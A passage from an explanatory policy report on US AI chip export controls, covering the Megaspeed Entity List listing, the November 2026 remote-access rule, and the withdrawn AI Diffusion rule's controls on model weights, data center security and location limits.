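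The Megaspeed case also concerns enforcement, because BIS had the power to list the company throughout, with or without the AI Diffusion rule. BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, only in November 2026, about seventeen months after the inspection. Exporters now need a license to sell these companies anything covered by US export law, and BIS will presume against granting one. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that any diversion had happened. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid upsetting relations with China.

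Megaspeed is one of several cases. The Department of Justice says it has charged seventeen defendants in six investigations since Trump returned to office with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips. At Harithas's price of $25,000 per chip, each billion dollars would buy 40,000 H100s, or fewer if they came in complete servers, which cost more per chip. If the charges are right, smugglers were diverting chips on the scale of the rule's caps for entire countries.

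### The controls of November 2026

The 2026 interim final rule was the first US export control written specifically for remote access to AI chips. Until then, "physical export controls" did not stop Chinese companies from using American chips through the cloud, as Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, had told Congress. The House had already passed his bill to change that.

BIS got there by controlling the chips in the data center. By Morrison Foerster's account, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data center providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. In H100s, that is:

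12,000,000 ÷ 15,825 ≈ 758 chips

A data center in Malaysia that rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company is below the licensing threshold, while one that rents out 1,000 is above it. BIS counts linked data centers together, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between them. The control also covers chips that a data center already has if it later starts renting them to Chinese customers. Operators that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a license. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

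The license requirement depends on what the supplier knows. If a Chinese developer rents chips through a convincing shell company, the supplier may have no reason to apply for a license. Egan described this problem eighteen months earlier.

The regulation tries to prevent diversion by requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion." Buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore put any number of chips in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. Harithas had suspected that the AI Diffusion rule steered foreign computing toward American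 firms, and the new regulation does so more openly.

Moolenaar welcomed the Commerce rule, saying in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it closed loopholes China had been exploiting "for years." By his account, then, the loopholes existed well before the withdrawal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) credited the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this had never happened before with a BIS rule.

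### What the old rule would have stopped

The table shows how the three sets of controls differ for a few typical transactions. The first column of rules covers both the period before the AI Diffusion rule and the eighteen months in which BIS did not enforce it.

| Transaction | Without the AI Diffusion rule | With it | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company buys 10,000 H100s | No license | License, within the country cap, or BIS approval as an operator | License, no cap |
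| Malaysian company buys 500 H100s | No license | No license | License |
| American cloud company sends 100,000 H100s to its own Malaysian data center | No license | BIS approval, within the 7 percent limit | No license, but reports |
| Emirati company buys 60,000 H100s | License | BIS approval as an operator, or a higher country cap | License, no cap |
| Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia | No license | No license for renting, but conditions on some operators | License for the chips' supplier |

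The withdrawal mattered most for large purchases by local companies in Southeast Asia. For eighteen months, these companies could buy chips in bulk without BIS seeing the orders first, in countries that the government later singled out for their risk of diversion. The AI Diffusion rule would have required licenses for those purchases. It would have done much less to restrict renting chips, and the 2026 interim final rule is stricter on renting.

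A change unrelated to either rule helped China more directly. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses for certain chips going to China itself, such as Nvidia's H200, and began to review applications case by case. The chips must have a TPP below 21,000, among other conditions. That limit is above the H100's TPP and well below the B200's, which is about 36,000 by Harithas's conversion. A Chinese company with such a license can get chips of that generation without using a smuggler or a data center in Malaysia.

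For the newest chips it still needs one or the other. BIS can apply its new controls to chips that companies in Malaysia or Thailand bought during the eighteen months, if the owners try to resell them or start renting them to Chinese customers. It has little power over chips that had already reached China.

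## What protection for model weights and for computing at home went with the rule?

A developer that cannot get enough American chips could instead steal a model that someone else trained on them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework* called this a potential "compute shortcut" for adversaries, because a copy of the weights gives the thief the result of months of computation on thousands of chips. The withdrawal of the AI Diffusion rule removed the first US export control on model weights, the security standards for foreign data centers that held them, and limits meant to keep most advanced computing in the United States and allied countries.

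### Which models the rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added entry 4E091 to its list of controlled goods to cover the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning counted toward the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not. BIS used the number of operations as a rough measure of what a model could do. It did not control models below the threshold because companies already stored them all over the world and foreign developers had their own.

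The country cap gives a sense of the scale. An H100's TPP works out at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Suppose a middle-tier country put its whole allowance of 49,900 H100s in one data center and ran them at 40 percent of their top speed:

49,900 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁹) = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days

So a capped country could have trained a model above the threshold in about two months. US export law would have applied to that model too, because the rule covered weights produced abroad on chips under US export controls.

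BIS exempted published weights, which anyone can download. It judged that their benefits to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks for the time being, and it knew of no published model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also exempted any private model that took less training than would be needed to match the best published one, since there would be little reason to steal it. Each better published model could therefore have raised the threshold.

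Meanwhile, models below the threshold would have become more capable. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a CNAS report, wrote that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, two years after BIS issued the rule, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model with:

10²⁶ ÷ 2³ = 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations

That is an eighth of the threshold, so 4E091 would not have covered the newer model. BIS would have needed a better measure fairly soon, and it had said it would consider better ones as they became available.

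### Storing a model in Malaysia

The rule required a license to send covered weights to any country, but made a broad exception for American and allied companies. For example, an American developer that has trained a private model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations might want to keep a copy in Malaysia so that customers there get faster answers.

1. The developer first compares its model with the best published one. If matching that one would take 4 × 10²⁶ operations, 4E091 does not apply and the developer can send the weights. If it would take only 2 × 10²⁶, the control applies.
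2. The developer then checks who will receive the weights. The exception covers companies with headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 top-tier allies, wherever they operate outside Macau and the embargoed countries. The developer's own Malaysian subsidiary qualifies.
3. The data center has to meet the rule's security standards. If it does, the developer needs no license.

A Malaysian bank that wanted the weights on its own servers would have needed a license, and BIS would have presumed against granting one. The bank could still have used the model over the network, which the rule did not newly restrict. Oddly, the developer could have published the weights for anyone to download without a license, even though it would have needed one to give them to the bank.

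### Training models for foreign customers

A foreign company could also have rented chips in the United States, trained a model there and taken the weights home. BIS addressed this in its guidance on "red flags," warning signs that an exporter should look into. If the customer or its parent company was headquartered outside the United States and the top-tier allies, BIS saw a "substantial risk" that a covered model would leave the country illegally.

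For example, an Indian company's American subsidiary might rent chips in Virginia to train such a model. The cloud provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer that it needed one. A provider that ignored the warning risked being treated as an accomplice.

*Throwing Away the Toaster*, by the law firm Sheppard Mullin in the National Law Review, described this as a presumption that certain cloud services would lead to an unauthorized export. The guidance is milder, since a provider could ask questions and proceed if the answers were satisfactory. Data center operators with BIS's approval faced a stricter rule. Without further permission, they could not train a covered model for a company based outside the top tier, or train one at a site outside it for anyone. They could fine-tune an existing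 model at such a site, using up to 25 percent of the operations used in its original training.

Sheppard Mullin also thought the withdrawal had reopened the remote-access loophole for Chinese companies, which BIS had called a concern in October 2023. The loophole had never closed, however, because nobody had been required to comply with the rule yet.

### Guards, audits and a limit on data leaving the building

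The rule's main protection against theft was its security standards, since a license requirement does not stop a thief. The standards applied to BIS-approved operators and to companies using the exception for weights. BIS gave both groups until 15 January 2026 to comply.

The data centers had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's security level for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside auditor had to certify this every year. BIS also required a server area without windows and either a roving guard patrol around the clock or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to vet anyone with unescorted access and exclude people who had worked for China's government, military or intelligence services.

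One of the requirements was designed for weights in particular. Operators had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights. If someone could extract the whole model through a connection in six months or less, the operator could offer only a narrow, carefully reviewed interface there, such as one for putting questions to the model. Take a model whose weights fill one terabyte, or a trillion bytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the stricter requirement would apply from:

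1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 15,800,000 ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

That is very slow for a modern data center, so almost any ordinary connection would have needed the narrow interface.

These standards had a large gap because they did not cover weights kept in the United States. A developer that kept its weights in Texas was not exporting them, so it did not need the exception or have to meet the exception's security conditions. The rule could therefore have made a copy in Malaysia harder to steal without better protecting the original in Texas.

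### Who wanted computing kept at home

American and allied operators with the near-worldwide approval faced both the training ban and the rule's limits on location. They could place at most 25 percent of their computing power outside the top tier of countries, and American operators could place at most 50 percent abroad.

During the week of the Gulf chip deals, Jimmy Goodrich, the RAND adviser, said he expected American companies to remain the largest users of chips in the Middle East. But if the equipment is "sitting thousands of miles away in the desert, how much control do you have?" he asked Axios. He also expected foreign subsidies to draw data centers abroad, as they had drawn the production of flat screens, semiconductors and solar panels.

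The training ban would have addressed much of this concern. An approved American operator could have run advanced models in Abu Dhabi but would have needed BIS's permission to train them there. But a government that seized the building would still have had the chips and perhaps the weights.

Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, made a similar argument in a 31 July 2025 letter to Secretaries Lutnick and Rubio (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). They wanted the replacement rule to encourage companies to keep most of their computing for frontier training in the United States, and to set strong security requirements for data centers abroad. The committee's press release, *Senators Warren and Rounds Call on Secretary Lutnick and Secretary Rubio* (2025), describes this as a request to "reinstate provisions" of the AI Diffusion rule. Yet the senators agreed that critics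 had "rightfully" called the rule "overly complicated and burdensome."

The senators' main evidence was that the US share of world semiconductor production fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent. This shows that a country can invent an industry and then lose most of its production, but the senators did not estimate how much AI computing was moving abroad. Their request was also narrower than the old limit, which counted all of a company's AI chips, including those that only ran finished models. The request would have brought back the difficulty of distinguishing chips used to train models from chips used to run them.

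Egan's CNAS report of July 2025 had much the same goal as the rule but relied more on partnerships. She wanted to keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, and to supply other partners with computing power somewhat below that level. Among her recommendations were:

- stronger enforcement of the existing export controls
- public investment in American AI projects overseas
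- individual agreements with Brazil and India
- continued work with Saudi Arabia and the UAE, with safeguards to stop them overtaking the United States in computing power
- work through international standards bodies on data center security

She also wanted to give partners useful AI applications so that fewer of them would feel they needed their own frontier computing. This approach avoids the resentment that caps caused, but partners can turn down the applications more easily than companies can ignore a regulation.

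Most of these people did not discuss model weights. Goodrich did not mention them to Axios, nor did Warren and Rounds in their letter. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, did mention them. According to MacKenzie's *Commerce to Repeal AI Export Controls, Hints at Replacement*, he called the rule "an important step forward" that had kept chips and "powerful model weights" from adversaries and their trading partners. But companies never had to comply with the rule, and even in force, it would have let most trading partners buy chips.

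### The cost of these protections

Matt Mittelsteadt argued against the control on model weights in his statement for the Cato Institute. He said many people had overlooked it, and that licensing and the cost of securing data centers could "meaningfully hold back" American AI abroad. He worried that the administration would drop the chip limits but keep the weight control.

The burden would have fallen on few companies at first, because few could afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. Those that could were mostly large, or rented computing from cloud providers that, according to Heim, already met most of the security requirements. Mittelsteadt's objection is stronger for customers. Banks, hospitals and governments in India or Poland may want to run a model on their own servers to keep their data on site. An American developer with a covered model would probably have had to refuse them,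 and they could have used a published model instead, perhaps a Chinese one.

The location limits had a different cost. Egan warned that permits and energy supply could hold back the construction of data centers in the United States. BIS had itself accepted that American developers might need large clusters abroad. But the limits were percentages, so a power shortage at home would also have limited what a company could build elsewhere. If an American company had enough power for 300,000 H100s at home and could not get more, its limits would have been:

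300,000 ÷ 0.5 = 600,000 chips worldwide, so 300,000 abroad

600,000 × 0.25 = 150,000 chips outside the top tier

Egan proposed building with Australia and the United Kingdom, which she saw as trusted partners that could relieve American bottlenecks. The AI Diffusion rule allowed this up to the 50 percent limit, since both countries were in the top tier. Her report also shows why dropping the limits altogether is risky. Some nondemocratic countries have plenty of energy and money and few regulatory obstacles, so frontier training could move there if American companies go wherever power is easiest to get.

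### What is left in December 2026

The 2026 interim final rule deleted 4E091, the control on model weights, as Morrison Foerster confirms. The summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the regulation's main changes, and none is a new control on weights. The new remote-access control applies only to customers from China and other embargoed countries, so an Indian company can rent chips from an American provider, train a model of any size and take the weights home without the license that 4E091 would have required.

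Stealing trade secrets is still a federal crime, and the catch-all export controls can still block particular transfers, but neither sets out how a data center operator must guard a model.

Security requirements for foreign data centers can still come from individual agreements. The US framework with the UAE promised "robust US security standards," according to Axios, although Egan wrote in July 2025 that the two governments were still working out the details. The AI Diffusion rule's requirements were public, so outside experts could check whether they were strict enough, which they can do with an agreement only if the governments publish it.

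The limits on location are also gone. The new regulation exempts American companies in Malaysia and the four other countries that BIS considers risky. This keeps more of the chips there with American companies, but Warren and Rounds had asked for chips to be kept in the United States, which the exemption does not do. BIS is taking comments on the regulation until 19 January 2027.
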